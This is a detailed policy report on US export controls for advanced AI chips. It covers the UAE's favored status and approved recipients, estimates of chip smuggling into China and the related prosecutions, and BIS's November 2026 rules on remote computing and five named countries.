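| In A:5 but not D:4, as after July 10 | No |

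BIS had to deal separately with the two classes of chips. The license requirement for the less powerful 3A090.b chips, such as Nvidia's A30, still followed the country-group formula, so BIS rewrote § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B) to cover "the UAE or a destination in" the D groups and made a matching change in 17 entries of the Commerce Control List.

The more powerful 3A090.a chips, such as the H100, were still under the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which covered the UAE regardless of its group. However, BIS was not enforcing that requirement for most buyers outside the formula's countries, so the change of group would have ended enforcement for most buyers in the UAE. In July, BIS issued another statement of its enforcement policy, announcing that it would continue to enforce the requirement for the UAE.

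Although Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates were all in A:5, exporters needed a license to send H100s to an Emirati bank but not to a German or Indian one.

### The approved recipients

Supplement No. 8 lists three kinds of approved recipient, which can receive the chips without a license or a license exception (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026).

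| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes |
| MGX | License, with favorable review | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License | No |

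The government exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, which are a large part of the Emirati economy. For example, suppliers would still need licenses to provide AI chips to ADNOC, the national oil company.

G42 is a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 is its cloud computing business. If Core42 orders 3,000 H100s for its own data center, the supplier needs no license. If Core42 plans to hand the servers over to an Emirati bank, the supplier does need one, because the bank is an end user and is not on the list.

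BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. As Morgan Lewis points out, BIS did not define the phrase. Being a U.S. company could depend on the place of incorporation, the headquarters or the nationality of the shareholders. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

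The regulation does not include this condition. A note in Supplement No. 8 ends the two companies' authorization on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 could therefore become an American company by any definition and still lose its authorization if BIS did nothing.

The third category covers only eight named companies, so a US cloud provider that is not on the list, such as CoreWeave, needs approval before it can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a license. BIS took a broader approach in November 2026, when it exempted qualifying US-headquartered companies from new license requirements in five other countries.

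BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. But MGX is not an approved recipient, and a supplier still has to apply for each license. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* makes the same distinction between favorable review and approval. BIS's statement appears in its explanation of the rule, not in the regulations.

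Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests and on the company's compliance record. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the request is approved, to start adding it to the list. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review license applications, have no stated role in these decisions.

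Approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. For example, a supplier that knows G42 will pass the chips to a company on the Entity List still needs a license.

### The May 2025 agreement and BIS's reasons

BIS linked the chip exemptions to an AI agreement that the United States and the UAE reached in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The plans included a one-gigawatt data center, the first part of a five-gigawatt complex. The Cipher Brief reports that, according to the White House, the UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The UAE also agreed to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers.

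Chip exports still required licenses under the agreement, and the first licenses excluded G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that G42 was to receive 20 percent of later shipments, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only approved American operators could run the data centers. BIS went well beyond that arrangement when it gave G42 its own exemption in July 2026.

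BIS also cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner of the United States in September 2024, a status that only India then shared. Its other reasons were Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States.

On diversion, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noted that it stations an export control officer there. It gave no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions. Its decision to keep requiring licenses for most Emirati companies suggests it did not consider the country's own controls sufficient for AI chips.

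The administration also saw a commercial benefit. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point for American technology. This supports selling chips there but does not explain why particular buyers should be exempt from licensing.

### Diversion risk and favored companies

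Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the change, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which relies on three former officials and two other people. Warren raised the warnings in her Senate Banking Committee letter to Lutnick. She described the UAE as a longstanding route for the illegal diversion of technology to China and the Middle East. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence had intercepted communications about Chinese plans to steal American technology through G42.

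These reports are a serious reason for caution about G42, but they do not show that anyone has diverted AI chips from its data centers. Warren also overstated the exemption when she wrote that G42 would have license-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology", because BIS approved G42 only for advanced computing items.

A more specific problem is that new shipments no longer need a license to which BIS could attach conditions. Earlier licenses for G42 came with security and reporting requirements, and Just Security argues that they also limited Chinese companies' remote access to the data centers. The National (2026) reports that in February 2026 G42 announced its own plans for protecting American chips, but a company can change a voluntary plan more easily than a license condition.

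BIS has since reduced the remote-access problem. Its November 2026 control on data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies applies worldwide. Because the control is in Part 744, approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override it. The control does not replace the other conditions, such as regular security reports.

Licensing also gave officials repeated chances to object. A former Commerce official told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the change would leave no room for debate within the administration. BIS can still remove a company from the list, and Squire Patton Boggs notes that the US government can revise the arrangement at any time. But removal would affect future shipments, and G42 would already have the chips shipped before then.

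Senator Warren raised a different objection, about the choice of companies. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She was referring to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

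These financial ties create a conflict of interest, although they do not prove that the investments caused the decision. The war with Iran and the 2025 agreement gave the administration other reasons to favor the UAE. BIS named G42, Core42 and MGX without explaining how it had assessed them, which made suspicion of a link harder to dispel. Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office asked the Commerce Department whether the White House had requested the UAE's change of group, and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved it.

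Just Security also raises a risk unrelated to China, that chips could be attacked even if they stay with their approved owners. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions in AI and also reached a chip deal with the United States in May 2025. But it was still in D:3 and D:4 in August 2026, and in November BIS restored the published license requirement for D:4 countries. Saudi buyers have no equivalent of Supplement No. 8:

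| Buyer of H100s under the July 2026 arrangements | In the UAE | In Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government ministry | No license | License |
| Leading state-backed AI company | No license for G42 | License for Humain |
| Microsoft subsidiary | No license | License |
| Local private bank | License | License |

The Saudi company Humain has obtained its chips through licensing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, on the condition that both companies meet security and reporting requirements. Just Security describes this as enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Humain received at least some of its chips in December, but it had spoken of buying 600,000 over three years, and G42 had sought 100,000 a year.

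Until July 2026, the US government treated the two companies similarly. Humain still has to wait for approval of each new license, and the government can still attach conditions to it. The country groups do not explain why the companies are now treated differently, since the UAE and Saudi Arabia had been in the same groups and the UAE's change of group alone would not have created a list of approved companies.

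Morgan Lewis expects the UAE arrangement to become a template for other partners, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment. Israel is already outside the chip formula because it is in A:6, so in July 2026 a bank in Tel Aviv could buy H100s without a license, while a bank in Dubai could not. Moving to A:5 would therefore benefit Israel mainly through wider access to STA, but Saudi Arabia would also get easier access to chips.

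## 2023 to 2026: chips and computing power that reached Chinese companies through third countries

After BIS widened its license requirement in October 2023, Chinese companies still got computing power from advanced American chips in two ways. Smugglers moved chips into China, often through Southeast Asia. Most of the transit countries in the known smuggling cases were outside the 2023 formula, but these are only the cases that investigators or journalists discovered. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centers over the internet. US rules mostly allowed these rentals, and BIS did not issue a rule to restrict them until November 2026.

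### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch calculated the total in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for inaccurate reports, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling.

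A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the undetected part. Cases involving two companies, the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 141,000 and 111,000 of the 282,000. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all 30,000 from the other cases. That makes about 191,000, or 153,000 after a 20 percent discount for inaccurate reports. The total then depends on what share of smuggling these cases represent:

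| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch's full model produces a similar range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Epoch's middle assumption for the detection rate is about 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence of the rate for chips.

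For the second calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers brought in without these sellers. This method gave a median of 700,000.

The results are close, but the methods are not fully independent, because Epoch used some of the same cases in both. It also took much of the market calculation from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. That study drew partly on 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An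 analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also starting from the CNAS figure. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. However, customs figures can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit, and not every server contains a controlled chip.

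Smuggling appears to have grown after the 2023 rule. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided as much computing power as about 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Much of the increase came from faster chips, since the estimated number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. In April 2025, the US began requiring a license to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch attributes some of the increase to this requirement, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

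### Prosecutions and investigations

In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia served as a front for Chinese buyers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the first charges in March 2026, against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, and two other men. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company, which they did not name, bought about $2.5 billion of the server maker's servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. They say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

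On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case, alleging that he arranged shipments to China for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao and an original defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, are fugitives. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, citing the Associated Press. It also reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and that the third original defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export control laws. Supermicro said in March that it was cooperating and that the defendants had acted against its policies.

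In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on October 10, 2025. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* lists China, Hong Kong and other restricted locations as destinations, and gives a sentencing date of February 18, 2026. Epoch, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China.

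Singapore has prosecuted a case under its own fraud laws. In July 2026, four people and four companies faced charges over server purchases from Dell, Supermicro and Asus, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Three of the companies belong to the Aperia group. Prosecutors say its officers falsely told suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. The fourth company's controller, Li Ming, allegedly lied to Supermicro about two planned purchases. Malay Mail (2025) reported the case's estimated value as $390 million.

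The Singapore charges do not establish that any chips reached China. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination (The Star, *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged*, 2026). Local media linked the case to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch includes roughly 15,600 H100s from the case in its total of diverted or missing chips.

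### The transit countries and the 2023 formula

The 2023 formula required a license for every buyer in most D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. Few of the places in these cases were on that list:

| Place | Relevant groups | In the formula | Connection to the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A:6 | No | Companies there allegedly deceived server suppliers |
| Malaysia | None | No | Servers from the Singapore case went there |
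| Thailand | None | No | Alleged route in a separate US case of March 2026 |
| Taiwan | A:6, D:3 | No | Supermicro's facilities there forwarded servers to Southeast Asia |
| Japan | A:5 | No | Liaw allegedly asked Sun to place an order through a Japanese company |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes | Senators named it among places with intermediaries |

The Thai case comes from NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). The mention of Vietnam comes from a March 2026 letter from senators to the Commerce Department, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website. The senators also named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and asked the department to consider suspending export licenses for intermediaries in all four countries. But the government was not enforcing a general license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the time, so many buyers there had no license to suspend.

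The indictment in the $2.5 billion case, the largest, does not name the country where the front company was based. The formula covered Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Burma but not most of Southeast Asia's larger data center markets, so the case does not show whether the formula left out the main route to Chinese companies.

The known cases suggest that the formula BIS used in 2023 covered the wrong countries in Southeast Asia. It included Laos but not Singapore or Malaysia, which both had far more trade in servers. That trade is also a reason for caution, because a place that handles more servers will probably have more smuggling cases even if its buyers are no less honest.

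The lack of a large smuggling case in the Gulf states is even harder to interpret. Licensing may have deterred smugglers, the risk of diversion may have been low from the start, or smuggling may have gone undetected. Prosecution records alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A license requirement for Singapore would have let BIS question the Aperia purchases before the servers shipped. But the suppliers had already asked who would use the servers, and prosecutors say the answers were false. A license application with the same answers might have been approved unless BIS had better information than the suppliers. Even inspections were unreliable in the Supermicro case, where the defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

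The headquarters test might not have helped either, because a local firm with local owners can pass it while secretly buying for someone in China.

### Why renting was mostly legal

A Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia receives only computing power, and the chips stay with their owner. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS treated providing computing capacity as a service, not as an export of the hardware. Under this approach, renting out a chip does not by itself require an export license. Alibaba's engineers could therefore generally train a model on rented H100s in Malaysia, even though a seller needed a license to supply Alibaba with the same chips.

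BIS had already raised the problem of identifying customers who develop large AI models in its October 2023 request for comments on cloud services. A provider can usually see who pays for an account and how many chips the customer uses, but it may not know who controls the customer or what the customer is training.

### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

On May 13, 2025, the day it called off enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS described some circumstances in which renting could involve a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) updated its earlier advisory opinions. It concerned the training of AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country and covered three activities:

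- supplying advanced chips to a data center operator that will use them for this training
- transferring chips that the operator already has, including through a change of end use or end user, so that the recipient can do the training
- supporting the training as a US person, even without supplying any chips

But these activities could require a license only if the person involved had "knowledge" that the AI model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS applied existing controls on those uses to AI training and did not create a general ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

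Suppose a data center in Singapore orders 3,000 H100s, and the distributor knows that the operator will rent them to a Shanghai company. If the company will use the chips to train a shopping assistant, the policy statement gives no reason to require a license. If the distributor knows that the model will help a Chinese military intelligence agency select targets, the distributor may need a license. An American engineer who helps train that model could also need one, even if the chips were already in Singapore.

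A model trained for a civilian purpose can later be put to military use. BIS wrote that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries and Macau. But a distributor will rarely know in advance that a particular model will be used this way, and a Chinese customer has no reason to volunteer the information. The statement also covered only training, although a military could benefit from running a finished model too.

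BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. A data center operator that relied on American chips would therefore have had reason to avoid some Chinese customers, but BIS set no minimum amount of computing power and no procedure for checking customers. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the guidance documents BIS released that day were not official rules.

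### The scale of overseas rentals

There is much less evidence on Chinese companies' rentals of computing power than on smuggling. Lawful rentals produce no indictments, and Epoch AI left them out of its estimate. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are commercially available to rent. This figure covers chips available to customers from all countries. But if Chinese companies rented only 7 percent of them, they would have nearly as much computing power as Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips.

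ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without requiring providers to identify their customers. Representative John Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited the loopholes "for years", but he gave no figures.

### Megaspeed

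Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, has been accused of both smuggling chips and renting them out. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company after a New York Times report in October 2025. According to Cherney of Reuters, the Times described chips sent to Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Such rentals were generally legal if Megaspeed owned the chips and had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed a license even if the chips never left Malaysia.

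The smuggling accusation against Megaspeed rests partly on about 50,000 Nvidia chips that are unaccounted for. Epoch AI reports that Bloomberg found the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Some of the remaining chips might have been in storage or on their way to a data center, so Epoch included the possibility that none had gone to China.

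Megaspeed denied breaking export rules in a statement on December 23, 2025. It said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its operations and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Malaysia's ministry said the same month that it had no clear evidence of violations so far, Crypto News Navigator reports. Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law.

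Nvidia defended Megaspeed, its former customer, for much of 2026. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reports that the company said investigators had "debunked" the claims of diversion, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on October 29 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". But counting the chips at a site does not account for chips that were never there. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in whether chips had been diverted, and Huang later acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

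Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia chips after that (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Many other companies build servers around Nvidia's chips, and they may keep selling to a customer after Nvidia stops.

Prosecutors filed charges over the alleged smuggling in December 2026 but have not charged Megaspeed itself. They allege that Shao hid orders for Megaspeed behind his own companies, and that some servers went to a Chinese conglomerate with ties to the military. According to Inquisitr, Huang had told lawmakers the week before the charges that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would "get to the bottom" of the matter. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

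The new charges also affect Epoch's April 2026 estimate of 282,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch counted the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases separately because the companies involved appeared to be different. If some of the same servers are in both cases, the estimate is too high.

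## November 2026: controls on remote computing and five countries named outside the groups

On November 16, 2026, BIS released the interim final rule that formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect three days later. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to any foreign data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also requires a license for chips going to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is in a D group. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", following a 2026 executive order.

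### The control on data centers

Before this rule, a Singaporean company could buy chips for its own data center and rent all of them to a company in Shanghai. BIS restricted this with a new end-use control, § 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to reexports and in-country transfers. BIS reviews applications case by case.

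The control covers direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller in Dubai that it knows will pass the computing power on to Shanghai. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers, the related .z products, and associated software and technology. The less powerful 3A090.b chips are included, but high-bandwidth memory sold separately is not.

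The data center can be in any foreign country, and the control depends on whether its customers are headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. For example, a data center in Frankfurt with a large customer headquartered in Shanghai falls under the control. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centers located in the embargoed countries.

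The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR. In Wiley's view, the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not fully reverse it. Renting out computing power is still not an export, but shipping a chip for that purpose, or changing a chip's use to that purpose, can now require a license.

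Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States. A sale of chips between two companies in Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, so a Shanghai company could apparently still rent those chips without anyone needing a license under this section.

The customer's purpose matters much less than it did under BIS's May 2025 policy statement. If a Shanghai company wants to rent 3,000 H100s in Frankfurt, even to train a customer-service chatbot, a supplier that knows about the rental now needs a license. BIS justifies the change on the grounds that a customer with this much computing power could train or run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

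BIS also expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of the customer, even through other companies. This goes further than the license requirement suggests. For example, if a Shanghai investor holds 30 percent of a Singaporean software company and its Singaporean founders hold the rest, the company's ultimate parent is not Chinese, but BIS would still expect a data center operator to find out about the investor.

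### The threshold of 12 million TPP

A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For two chips that are common in data centers, Nvidia's H200 (about 15,800 TPP) and B200 (36,000 TPP), the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so five full racks exceed the threshold.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so 12 million TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

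12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000

Chips rarely reach their peak speed during training. If they average 40 percent of it, the cluster performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10²⁶ training operations, which would take this cluster:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

Training with 8-bit numbers would take roughly half as long, but a Chinese company that stays under the threshold still can't train a model of that size at one data center in a useful time. It could train smaller models there, or run a finished model for its customers.

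The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 200 B200s to the same Shanghai company at each of two sites in Frankfurt, each site provides 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the control applies because together they provide 14.4 million TPP.

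The rule is less clear about whether to add up the computing power provided to different customers. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 B200s from a data center, it provides 3.6 million TPP to each and 36 million in total. A cautious operator would use the total. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way computing power is added up to be key subjects for industry comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve these customers from the rest.

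A Chinese company could also split its rentals among providers. If it rented 300 B200s from each of five unrelated companies, it would have 1,500 chips, but each provider would supply only 10.8 million TPP. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, but it could work well for running finished models. Because TPP measures the chips' speed and not the length of the rental, the threshold alone does not distinguish a one-week rental from a three-year contract.

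### Chips already in a data center

A control based on what the seller knew at the time of the sale had a weakness, because a data center's customers can change after its chips arrive. Under § 744.24, a later change of use can also require a license. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt buys 1,000 B200s for a German bank. Two years later the bank leaves, and the operator wants to rent 500 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. The operator needs a US license for this change of use, even though the chips stay in the same building and keep the same owner.

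The duty applies to the owner or operator of the data center, or anyone else who makes the transfer, even if they had no part in the original sale. A company that knows about the prohibited use can't rely on the usual *de minimis* allowance for foreign-made products.

BIS gave data centers that were already supplying these customers above the threshold 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides.

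The threat concerns future chips, probably because existing ones are legally hard to control. If the chips arrived before the rule and the operator keeps using them in the same way, there may be no new export or transfer to penalize. The threat is still serious for a cloud provider that buys new chips every year, but much less so for an operator that has already filled its only data center.

BIS allowed a separate 30-day grace period, under certain conditions, for chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

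### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online stores and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They can use a lot of computing power, so the exemption could be valuable to Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad.

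Enforcing it may be difficult. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s for product recommendations during the day and use them to train a language model at night. The operator can count the chips but usually can't see what the customer is computing. Some products are also hard to classify. A list of suggested shoes is clearly a recommendation, but a shopping assistant that also answers questions and writes reviews is built on a general language model, which is the kind of system BIS wants to control.

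### Five countries that no D group contains

BIS also restored the published license requirement for advanced chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and added five countries by name. They have little in common in the country groups:

| Country | Group A | Group B | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | None | Yes | None |
| Malaysia | None | Yes | None |
| Thailand | None | Yes | None |
| Singapore | A:6 | Yes | None |
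| Brazil | A:2, A:4 | Yes | None |

Brazil is in A:2 and A:4 because it belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Group B is the only group that contains all five countries. It has 173 members, including Germany.

BIS could have moved the five countries into a D group, but this would have affected much more than AI chips. Moving Malaysia from B to D:1 would have stopped exporters from using LVS, GBS or TSR for ordinary goods going there. Adding Malaysia to D:4 would have brought in controls on missile and drone projects. For Singapore, neither change would have been enough, because the 2023 formula leaves out any country in A:5 or A:6. BIS would also have had to remove Singapore from A:6, and exporters would then have lost access to STA for shipments there.

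BIS presents the five-country requirement as an addition to the current ones, which have covered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) by name since July. If the restored requirement keeps the 2023 exclusion for partner countries, the result is:

Covered destinations = [(D:1 ∪ D:4 ∪ D:5) − (A:5 ∪ A:6)] ∪ {UAE, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil}

Under the August 2026 groups, the part in square brackets still covers 45 destinations. Since 2023, Nicaragua has joined and the UAE has left. The six named countries bring the total to 51.

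BIS describes the diversion risk in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in its summary and as "unacceptable" in its background discussion. These are different standards, because a risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable. The choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand fits the smuggling cases of the past two years, and reports about Megaspeed mentioned chips in Indonesia. Brazil did not appear in the smuggling cases. BIS did not list Taiwan or Japan, although both appeared in them.

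### American companies in the five countries

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States or their foreign subsidiaries, as long as the shipments are reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the filings are monthly.

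Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan has orders for 3,000 B200s from three companies with data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor: a Microsoft subsidiary, a German carmaker and a Malaysian telephone company. The manufacturer can ship to Microsoft's subsidiary without a license and report the shipment afterward. It needs a license for the other two, even though Germany is in A:5.

This arrangement is more generous to American companies than the one in the UAE, where BIS exempted eight companies by name. A smaller US cloud provider such as CoreWeave can receive chips in Johor without a license, but needs a license in Abu Dhabi unless BIS approves the company.

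The exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in Southeast Asia, and BIS learns from the reports where the chips went. But BIS does not review transactions beforehand, and an American headquarters is weak evidence that a buyer is honest. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2025, was a Texas company. The exemption does not override § 744.24, so a supplier would still need a license if it knew that Microsoft's data center in Johor would provide more than 12 million TPP to a company in Shanghai.

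### Adding countries and punishing evasion

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A country can therefore come under the chip requirement without any change to its groups. This is faster and more precise than moving it into D:4, but gives exporters less warning. A company planning a data center in the Philippines can't predict from the existing groups whether it will need licenses next year.

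BIS also warned that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It listed several possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in US export controls
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

The third item could mean changing a country's group. BIS might, for example, remove a partner from A:6, which would restrict trade in goods unrelated to AI. Import restrictions would go further, because they would affect a country's sales to the United States as well as its purchases.

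### The parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that remain

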